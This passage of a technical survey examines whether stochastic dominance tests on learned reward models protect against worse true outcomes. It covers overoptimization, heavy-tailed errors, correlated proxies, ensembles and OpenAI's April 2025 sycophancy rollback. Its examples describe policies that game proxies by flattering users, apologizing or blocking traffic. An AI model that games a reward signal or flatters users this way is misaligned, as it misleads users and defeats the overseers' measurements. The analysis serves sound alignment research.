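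Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging rewards. They prove that, under weak conditions, only one family of methods for combining rewards always ranks responses consistently, and averaging belongs to it. Preference data show how much more a user values one response than another, but not where that user's scale starts. Adding 10 to all of one user type's rewards can change which type looks worst off, and so which response maximizes the minimum reward, but the response with the highest average stays the same. SDPO also avoids this problem, because it compares each person's new lottery with that person's old one, so the added constant cancels.

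## What is left of the guarantee when the reward is wrong?

A dominance test compares measured rewards, so a policy can pass it while its true rewards are worse than the reference policy's. The guarantee still holds in full if the measured rewards have the wrong values but rank all outcomes correctly. If they rank some outcomes wrongly, a policy can pass the test and still be worse than the reference at every threshold of true reward.

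### Errors that preserve the ranking

If the true reward is a non-decreasing function of the proxy reward, a policy that dominates the reference policy on the proxy also dominates it on the true reward, even if the developer doesn't know the function. This holds because, as the second section explained, dominance is preserved when a rescaling of the reward never reverses the order of two outcomes.

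A higher average doesn't carry over to the true reward in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues that, unless the proxy equals the true reward up to scaling, one policy can have a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward.

The function has to apply to the whole return. If the true reward of each step is the square root of its proxy reward, an episode with proxy rewards of 9 and 0 has a higher proxy return than one with 4 and 4 (9 versus 8) but a lower true return (3 versus 4).

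The function also has to be the same for every prompt if the developer tests only for pooled dominance. In the earlier example, the reference scored 0 on prompt A and 10 on prompt B, and the learned policy scored 10 and 1. If the proxy exaggerates scores on A tenfold, the learned policy's true scores are 1 and 1, and it no longer dominates on the pool. This error would not break conditional dominance, which depends only on comparisons within each prompt.

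A noisy proxy can also be harmless. Dominance on the proxy again implies dominance on the true reward if two conditions hold for every reward threshold. The chance that a response with a given proxy score has a true reward above the threshold must never fall as the score rises, and it must be the same under both policies. Best-of-n sampling and the exact KL-regularized optimum always meet the second condition on a single prompt, because they change the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor.

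The first condition holds if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true reward in this case. With X for the true reward and Z for the noise, each extra point of proxy reward adds

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward on average. If the variances are equal, half the measured gain is real. The developer will be disappointed by the size of the improvement, but the policy still dominates.

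### A proxy that prefers flattery

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, and the reward model scores agreeing with the user above telling the truth, as people sometimes do.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1 | 2 |
| Flattering and wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

The reference gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so its proxy reward and its true reward are each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. A policy that always flatters gets a proxy reward of 2 every time, so it dominates the reference on the proxy. But its true reward is always 0, so the reference dominates it on true reward. Whatever their attitude to risk, an overseer who trusted the proxy would accept the policy, and one who knew the true rewards would reject it.

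A KL penalty reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. With β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum flatters 67% of the time, answers correctly 24% and refuses 9%. The chance of a true reward above 0 falls from 67% under the reference policy to 33%, and the chance of one above 1 falls from 33% to 24%. Both chances are lower than the reference's at every positive β.

Reward models do learn mistakes of this sort. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If unhelpful apologies outscore good answers, a policy can dominate the reference policy on that score by apologizing more.

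### Errors of limited size

Part of the guarantee survives if the proxy return and the true return never differ by more than e. Write Q_L(p) and Q_R(p) for the proxy quantiles of the learned and reference policies, and T_L(p) and T_R(p) for the true ones. An error of at most e can't move a quantile by more than e, so

T_L(p) ≥ Q_L(p) − e ≥ Q_R(p) − e ≥ T_R(p) − 2e.

The middle step follows from dominance on the proxy, and the other two follow from the error bound. No true quantile can therefore fall more than 2e below the reference policy's. The same is true of CVaR, because it is an average of quantiles.

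The limit can be reached. Suppose the reference policy's true return is always 5 and its proxy return is 1 too low, while the learned policy's true return is always 3 and its proxy return is 1 too high. Both proxy returns are then 4, so the learned policy passes the dominance test even though its true return is 2 lower.

An error that is the same for every outcome does no harm, so only the spread of the errors matters. If the proxy overrates every return by between 4 and 5 points, no quantile of the learned policy's true return can be more than 1 point below the reference's. A developer who knew the error bound e could restore full dominance on the true reward by requiring the learned policy to beat the reference by 2e at every quantile. But the reference itself would not meet that requirement, so there might be no policy that did.

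Reward errors add up over an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 per step can produce an error of up to 1 in the return, so the learned policy's true quantiles could fall as much as 2 below the reference policy's.

Often there is no useful limit on how far the proxy reward can depart from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is based on commuting time, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. A policy trained on the proxy stops a car on a highway on-ramp and leaves it there. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, which raises the average speed, while the cars behind the stopped one wait indefinitely. The longer they wait, the further the proxy departs from the true reward.

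### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on responses from the reference policy. That average can be small even if the model is badly wrong about a rare kind of response, and training can then make those responses common.

In a variant of the three-answer example, the reference answers correctly 60% of the time, refuses 39% of the time and flatters 1% of the time. Adding 1 to every proxy reward doesn't change any comparison, and it makes the proxy exactly right about correct answers and refusals. The proxy then overrates flattery by 3 points, so its average error is 0.03 under the reference but 3 under a policy that always flatters.

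Best-of-n sampling shows what happens in between. It picks a flattering answer whenever one appears among the n draws.

| n | Flattering answers | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the reference) | 1.0% | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.63 | 0.73 |

The mean true reward rises at first, because a few extra draws mostly replace refusals with correct answers. It peaks at n = 4 and is below the reference's from n = 23 onward. But dominance on the true reward already fails at n = 2, where the worst outcome becomes twice as common. A developer who could measure the true mean would still see an improvement at n = 2.

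### Rare harms

Errors of this kind are especially likely at the harmful end of a cost distribution. If the reference gives a certain kind of dangerous advice once in 100,000 responses, a training set of 100,000 of its responses has a 37% chance of containing no example. If the set contains one example, getting it wrong barely raises the cost model's average training error. Yet a dominance constraint on cost is most valuable at the highest quantiles, where these responses would fall if they were scored correctly.

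A proxy reward can be accurate overall and still miss rare disasters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Suppose a proxy has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is exactly right except on one response in 10,000, which is a disaster with a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of 0. The mean squared error is 0.01, so the correlation is at least 0.99. A policy could replace harmless responses that have a proxy reward of 0 with such disasters without changing its distribution of proxy rewards.

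Putting more weight on the costliest responses, as some versions of RAD do, doesn't solve this problem, because the cost model determines which responses those are. If the model rates a harmful response as harmless, that response doesn't get the extra weight, and RAD gives it the bonus meant for safe responses.

Developers can deliberately collect harmful examples, for instance by writing prompts designed to produce them. This gives the cost model much more data on known harms, but it helps less with harms nobody has thought of.

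### Overoptimization

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reward-model training, this effect is called overoptimization, in which pushing the proxy reward up eventually pushes the true reward down. Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of it in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

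The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score well:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the training method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using n up to 1,000, then checked it up to 60,000. According to that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding ratio is about 7.4.

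These results are direct evidence that dominance on a learned proxy need not carry over to the gold score. Best-of-1,000 dominates best-of-100 on the proxy for every prompt, by the same argument that shows best-of-n dominates the reference. But if best-of-1,000 has a lower average gold score, it can't dominate best-of-100 on the gold score. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed noise would never make the gold score fall, so the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than that.

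Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. The policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than the one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

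Later work finds the same pattern with other methods. DPO and similar methods don't train a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their win rates as judged by GPT-4. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

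How far a developer can safely optimize depends on the amount of preference data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference chooses among them without knowing the rewards. A policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, can then raise the mean true reward by at most

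σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit holds whatever reward model the developer fits, and even if the labels contain no noise.

Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. If a comparison is informative only about its own prompt, p is about 1/1,000 and the logarithm is about 6.4. The limit on the gain is then about 3.6σ, and moving more than 6.4 nats from the reference can't raise it. Ten times as much data would raise these figures only to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ.

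Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve that grew with the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The result helps a developer decide when to stop, but it only limits how much the mean can improve, not how much any quantile can fall.

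### Heavy-tailed errors

Most of the damage in these experiments came with a large KL divergence. But a strict KL penalty may not be enough to prevent such damage if the errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

Suppose errors in the reward model give the reference policy's responses a proxy score above x with probability 1/x². Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion responses and average two million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 times, and is otherwise like the reference, has a mean proxy reward about 20 points higher, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.00015 nats. With a higher cutoff, a policy could have a larger gain and a smaller divergence.

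This policy also dominates the reference on the proxy, because it makes every response above the cutoff more likely and every response below it slightly less likely. So it passes both tests, although its measured improvement is almost entirely error. The true rewards hardly change, since the two policies differ in about one response in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimization achieves nothing. The policy need not be worse than the reference, but it would be if the responses with extreme errors were disastrous.

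The conclusion is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its mean under the KL-regularized optimum then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Both conditions matter. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting ever higher proxy scores doesn't keep raising the true reward. Errors in this example are larger for mediocre outcomes, so those outcomes get most of the highest scores.

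To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by less than 0.03.

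That is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, which are small and old by current standards. It also means heavy tails probably don't explain the results of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward errors in that work depended on the true reward, so the responses with the most inflated scores tended to be bad.

Capping the proxy reward limits how much extreme scores can affect the average, and it can't break first-order dominance because a cap never reverses the order of two scores. Training on ranks has the same advantage. However, neither change corrects a wrong ranking, and Kwa and colleagues note that a cap can introduce errors of its own. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

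### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the observation that designers choose proxies that work for familiar behaviour. They require only that the proxy have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Let G be the learned policy's gain in mean true reward over the reference and G̃ its gain in mean proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

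G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the section on closeness, without the factor of ½.

The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

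In the example with rare flattery, r is 0.83. The table compares the formula's guaranteed change in mean true reward with the actual change.

| n | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least +0.13 | +0.22 |
| 4 | at least +0.21 | +0.31 |
| 16 | at least +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 100 | at least −0.94 | −0.86 |

For n = 2, 4 and 16, the formula correctly guarantees a higher mean. But it guarantees nothing about quantiles, and flattery becomes more common as n grows. Guaranteeing that the true reward exceeds a threshold at least as often as before would require the proxy to correlate positively with the chance of exceeding it. Here the proxy's correlation with the true reward being above 0 is −0.27, because flattery, the only answer that fails this test, has the highest proxy score.

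A developer can turn the formula into a training objective by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The reference policy scores zero on the formula's right-hand side, so a policy that scores at least zero can't have a lower mean true reward than the reference. In some environments, no policy scores above zero even though one better than the reference exists. The developer also needs to know r, which requires a sample of true rewards, and a small sample may miss the rare errors that matter.

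In tasks with many steps, the divergence has to cover the states the policy visits as well as its actions. In the diabetes simulator used by Laidlaw and colleagues, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of doses but moves blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't guarantee a higher true reward in general. For a language model that writes one response per prompt, penalties on action probabilities are equivalent to penalties that also cover states.

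They tested the penalties in five environments. The proxy for the diabetes task put too much weight on the price of insulin. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In the gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and see every tomato plant as watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Reference | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
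|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the true reward worse than the reference policy's in every environment. With the chi-squared penalty, the median true reward was higher than the reference policy's in all five environments, although the improvement for the language model was small.

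These figures are optimistic because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who can't see the true reward couldn't identify. In the traffic task, reducing the chi-squared penalty to a quarter of its best strength lowered the median from −1,150 to −54,350. The language model was also small, with 1.4 billion parameters, and its proxy had 70 million. In a separate test, the five chi-squared runs had win rates of 52% to 54% against the reference. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them had exploited the proxy. None of these results show whether the learned policies dominated the reference on the true reward.

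### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a case in a deployed system, GPT-4o, which was then the model behind ChatGPT. An update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

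Before launch, the new version's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the full rollback took about a day.

OpenAI says the user tests relied on aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those tests compared averages, not distributions, so they could have missed a small group of users who were much worse off. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even one in 100,000 users would be 5,000 people.

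A dominance test on the same ratings would probably not have stopped the launch, though. A rating is either up or down, and for an outcome with only two values, dominance just means a higher average. Testing each group of users separately would have helped only if the people harmed by flattery had rated it badly, and some may have liked it. The expert testers noticed a problem because they judged something the ratings did not measure. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

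## Does it help to require dominance under every plausible reward model?

A developer can build second opinions, like those of GPT-4o's expert testers, into the dominance test by keeping a set of reward models that are all consistent with the evidence. A learned policy passes only if

P_learned(r > z) ≥ P_reference(r > z) for every threshold z and every reward model r in the set.

A policy that dominates the reference under every plausible reward model also dominates it under the true reward, provided the set of models includes the true reward or one that ranks outcomes in the same order. The reference policy always meets this requirement, because it ties with itself under every model. SDPO's guarantee for every reward consistent with a ranking has this form, and so does the goal of Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance.

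The three-answer question from the previous section illustrates the requirement. The proxy ranks flattery first, a correct answer second and refusal last. The true reward ranks the correct answer first, refusal second and flattery last. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time.

Suppose the developer can't tell which ranking is right and requires dominance under both. The share of flattering answers can't fall under the proxy and can't rise under the true reward, so it stays at one third. The policy can still replace refusals with correct answers, which both models rank higher. The best policy that passes never refuses, and it raises the mean true reward from 1 to 1.33. A policy that always flatters now fails, but so does one that always answers correctly, because it never gets the proxy's top score.

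### Higher expected reward under every model

Researchers have studied a weaker requirement much more, in which only the expected reward has to be at least the reference's under every model. The usual objective is

max over π of min over r of (E_π[r] − E_reference[r]).

This has the same structure as robust baseline regret, except that the uncertainty is about the reward instead of the environment. The best policy therefore again scores at least zero.

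Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used this objective for a learner that watches an expert without knowing the reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted average of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it avoids collisions, with unknown, nonnegative weights. For any policy, the worst weighting puts all the weight on the feature where the policy does worst relative to the expert. A policy with a score of at least zero therefore has at least the expert's expected total on every feature.

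Their algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worse than the expert. The final policy picks one of these policies at random at the start of each run.

The researchers tested the new method in a simple driving simulator. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions a second. The policy learned by an older method, which matches the expert's feature totals, had the same collision rate, while the new method's policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and deliberately hit cars 2.23 times a second, but the policy the new method learned from it had no collisions. The new method could improve on both experts because the researchers had specified which direction was good for each feature.

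As with the user groups in MaxMin-RLHF, the result depends on subtracting the reference's reward. Here is an example with two reward models.

| | Reward under model 1 | Reward under model 2 | Worst reward | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 11 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Policy B | 2 | 2 | 2 | −8 |

A developer who maximized the worst reward would choose B, although it is 8 points worse than the reference under model 1. Maximizing the worst gain over the reference would instead lead them to choose A, which is better than the reference under both models.

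In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call these two approaches absolute and relative pessimism. They apply relative pessimism to learning from a log, where the developer is uncertain about the value function, which predicts the future reward of each action. A second network, the critic, is trained to find a value function that fits the log and makes the learned policy look as bad as possible compared with the policy that produced the log. A setting determines how much weight the critic's training puts on fitting the log.

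The true value function fits the log perfectly, so the critic's estimate of the learned policy's gain over the logging policy never exceeds the true gain. The estimate for the logging policy is zero. The policy with the highest estimate therefore has an expected return at least as high as the logging policy's, whatever weight is placed on fitting the log. The proof assumes unlimited data and networks that can represent both the true value function and the logging policy.

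In one benchmark task, the method beat the logging policy with weights from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only within a narrow range. At a weight of zero, the critic does not use the rewards and the method resembles imitation.

### An adversary that has to fit the preferences

For a language model, the developer has to decide how badly a reward model can fit the preference data and still count as plausible. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid a sharp cut-off with the objective

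max over π of min over r of {η × (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r)}.

It has four parts:

1. L(r) measures how badly reward model r predicts the recorded preferences. It is the average of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.
2. An adversary picks the reward model with the lowest total. It can make the learned policy look bad, but a model that fits the data poorly raises L(r).
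3. E_base[r] is the expected reward of a baseline policy. The researchers subtract it because preferences reveal only differences in reward.
4. The learned policy maximizes what remains, with the usual KL penalty.

The number η sets how much extra loss the adversary will accept to lower the learned policy's advantage. Suppose one reward model has a loss of 0.50 and gives the policy an advantage of 3, while another has a loss of 0.51 and gives it an advantage of −1. The adversary minimizes the loss plus η times the advantage. With η = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, this total is 0.515 for the first model and 0.505 for the second, before the KL penalty, so the adversary picks the second. If the second model's loss were above 0.52, the adversary would pick the first.

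If the baseline is the reference, this objective comes with an approximate guarantee. The reference's score is the loss of the best-fitting reward model, L_min, and the selected policy scores at least as much. If the true reward r* is among the candidate models, the policy's mean true reward can therefore fall below the reference's by at most

(L(r*) − L_min)/η.

For example, if the true reward's loss is 0.001 higher than the best model's, the limit with η = 0.005 is 0.2.

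Liu, Lu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of any policy that the data cover well. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 5, getting the bound below 1 point would take hundreds of millions of comparisons.

The objective looks hard to optimize, but it reduces to a simple loss. Under some conditions on the set of reward models, swapping the order of the maximum and minimum gives the same solution. The best policy for a fixed reward is then the KL-regularized optimum, and writing the reward in terms of that policy, as DPO does, gives

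(DPO loss) + ηβ × E_base[−log π(y|x)].

The second term makes the model imitate the baseline's responses, which in practice are the chosen responses from the dataset. This directly discourages the failure described in the section on AOT, in which most of the probability moved to a bad response outside the dataset.

They tested Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) on two models with about 7 billion parameters. RPO kept the chosen responses notably more likely than DPO did. GPT-4 gave RPO win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO, but with 150 comparisons each, both are within sampling error of a tie. On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, RPO scored 23.28 to DPO's 21.15 for one model and 15.51 to 15.36 for the other. The original models still had win rates of 21% and 28% against RPO.

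*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses the reference policy in a pessimistic objective. Its penalty increases with the distance between a response's internal features and the average features of the reference policy's responses.

### Every reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Their adversary can choose any reward with a given mean and variance under the reference policy and a given correlation with the proxy. With r for the correlation, G̃ for the gain in mean proxy reward, and χ² for the chi-squared divergence, the worst possible gain in mean true reward is

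r × G̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G̃²).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The formula covers only policies whose actions the reference also sometimes takes. The correlation doesn't constrain the rewards of other actions, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily low.

In the rare-flattery example, where the reference policy flatters 1% of the time, the new formula's guarantee for best-of-n sampling is at least as strong as the earlier formula's at every n.

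| n | Earlier guarantee | New guarantee | Actual change in mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| 4 | +0.21 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| 16 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 100 | −0.94 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The new guarantee is so close to the actual change because only two reward functions meet the adversary's conditions when there are just three answers. One is the true reward, and the other rates flattery far above a correct answer. The policy with the largest guaranteed gain in the mean answers correctly 97% of the time and flatters 3% of the time, three times as often as the reference. Requiring dominance under both rewards would keep flattery at 1% and allow correct answers 99% of the time. Here, the stricter requirement also gives a higher mean true reward, 1.98 against 1.94.

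Liu, Sun and Zheng report that their policies had better worst-case rewards in five environments than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly because they trained their policies on the worst case. Their policies also had higher and more consistent average rewards across a wide range of correlations.

### Opposite rewards and sums of rewards

Requiring dominance under every reward model in a set can prevent all measurable improvement if the set is too wide. Suppose the set contains both r and −r. Dominance under r requires F(z) ≤ G(z) at every threshold z, where F and G are the distribution functions of r under the learned policy and the reference. Dominance under −r requires the reverse inequality, so the learned policy must have the same distribution of r as the reference. It can still differ from the reference in ways that r does not measure, such as wording.

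Syed and Schapire describe the same limit for expected rewards. If the developer does not know whether a feature is good or bad and so includes both it and its negative, the best guaranteed gain is zero and the learner has to mimic the expert. If the set contains every possible reward, only the reference itself passes the dominance test. Any other policy makes some response less likely than the reference does, so it fails under the reward that gives 1 to that response and 0 to all others.

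A set of reward models can also be too narrow because dominance under r₁ and under r₂ does not imply dominance under their sum. Suppose, as in the ORDO example, the reference policy yields rewards (r₁, r₂) of (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chance, and the learned policy yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chance. Each reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance under both policies, so the learned policy meets the dominance requirement for each. But it does not dominate under the sum, which is always 1 under the learned policy and 2 half the time under the reference.

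A cautious overseer might welcome that change. But if the two policies swapped roles, the learned policy would still pass both tests, even though its sum would be 0 half the time and the reference policy's sum would always be 1. The learned policy would then fail even second-order dominance on the sum.

When r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two types of user, Shirali and colleagues argue for judging a shared policy by the average, so sums matter. Higher expected reward does carry over to sums. If a policy at least matches the reference's expected value of both r₁ and r₂, it also does so for r₁ + r₂ and any other combination with non-negative weights. But rescaling the reward can remove an advantage in expected reward, while it can't remove dominance.

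A developer who wants both kinds of protection can require that some coupling pair the two policies' outcomes so that, in every pair, the learned policy's outcome scores at least as high as the reference policy's on both r₁ and r₂. The learned policy then dominates on every function that is nondecreasing in both rewards, including their sum. This requirement is the first section's definition of dominance for multiple scores, and it is stricter than testing each reward separately.

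### Scores that preferences leave undetermined

Preferences reveal only differences in reward, so each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that a fixed minimum on expected reward depends on these zero points, while a minimum gain over the reference policy does not.

Pooled dominance does depend on them. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the learned policy dominated on the pooled scores. If we add 20 to every score on A, the reference gets 20 and 10 and the learned policy gets 30 and 1. The learned policy now has the lowest score, so it no longer dominates.

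Comparisons within a prompt can't distinguish the two scales, so a set of all plausible reward models must contain both. It must also contain models in which the scores for different prompts don't overlap. Under such a model, a policy dominates on the pool only if it dominates on each prompt. Requiring pooled dominance under every reward model that fits the preferences is therefore the same as requiring conditional dominance.

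### Reward-model ensembles

In practice, developers usually represent uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble of reward models, for example from several training runs. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores, namely the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of

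−β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

This is close to the average when β is large and to the minimum when β is small. Suppose eight models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. The formula gives −0.46 at β = 1 and −1.84 at β = 0.1. The variance rule gives −0.22 at β = 1 and −13.0 at β = 0.1 if we use 1/(2β), the theoretically recommended multiple for normally distributed scores. The last figure is far below any model's score, so the rule can be much too pessimistic when the scores fall into two separate groups.

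Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, but it reports that Coste and colleagues found that the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but found that ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking and that their members can share failure modes. They also found that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

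Adding reward models to an ensemble can't remove an error they all share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the variance of the error only to 55% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble of n independently drawn models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of n^(−1/2). But if annotators consistently favour flattery, models retrained on their labels will reward it too, and a policy that always flatters could then dominate the reference under every model.

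*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) examines the effects of correlation and diversity among generative reward models that are combined when a language model selects its answers. Calibrating the weight given to each reward model reduced reward hacking in visual question answering and mathematical reasoning while preserving performance.

Most of these rules also merge the scores before comparing policies. The exact KL-regularized optimum dominates the reference on the merged score but may not dominate it under individual reward models. Taking the minimum score can lead to the same mistake as choosing policy B in the earlier table. The minimum also depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

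### How wide to make the set

Adding a reward model to the set can only reduce the number of policies that pass. The table shows the range of mean true rewards among passing policies in the earlier example with three equally likely answers, now with a third reward model. This model gives refusal a reward of 2, a correct answer 1 and flattery 0.

| Reward models in the set | Dominance under each | Higher or equal mean under each |
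|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 to 1.33 | 0 to 2 |
| Proxy and true reward | 1 to 1.33 | 1 to 2 |
| Proxy, true reward and third model | 1 | 1 to 2 |

Adding the true reward rules out every policy with a mean below the reference's, and the best policy that passes the dominance test stays the same. Adding the third model gives no further protection and leaves only the reference, because each answer now scores highest under some model and so none can become less common. The weaker test of means still allows a policy that always answers correctly, but this depends on the exact scores. If the proxy gave flattery 10 instead of 2, that policy would fail the test of means, while the dominance column would not change.

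A developer therefore gains most from adding models that detect a failure the others miss. For GPT-4o, a model trained on expert judgements of sycophancy would probably have been more useful than ten models trained on the same user ratings. Adding a model whose scores differ from the others' only because of noise blocks improvements without making the policy safer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical theory, includes the question of when optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

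Nobody appears to have published a test of full dominance across an ensemble of language-model reward models. The closest experiment is SDPO's, which used a simulated robot and two rankers. Adding reward models to a language-model test would require no extra responses, since they can all score the same samples from the two policies. But each added reward model, like each separate test for a prompt, gives a good policy another chance to fail because of sampling error.
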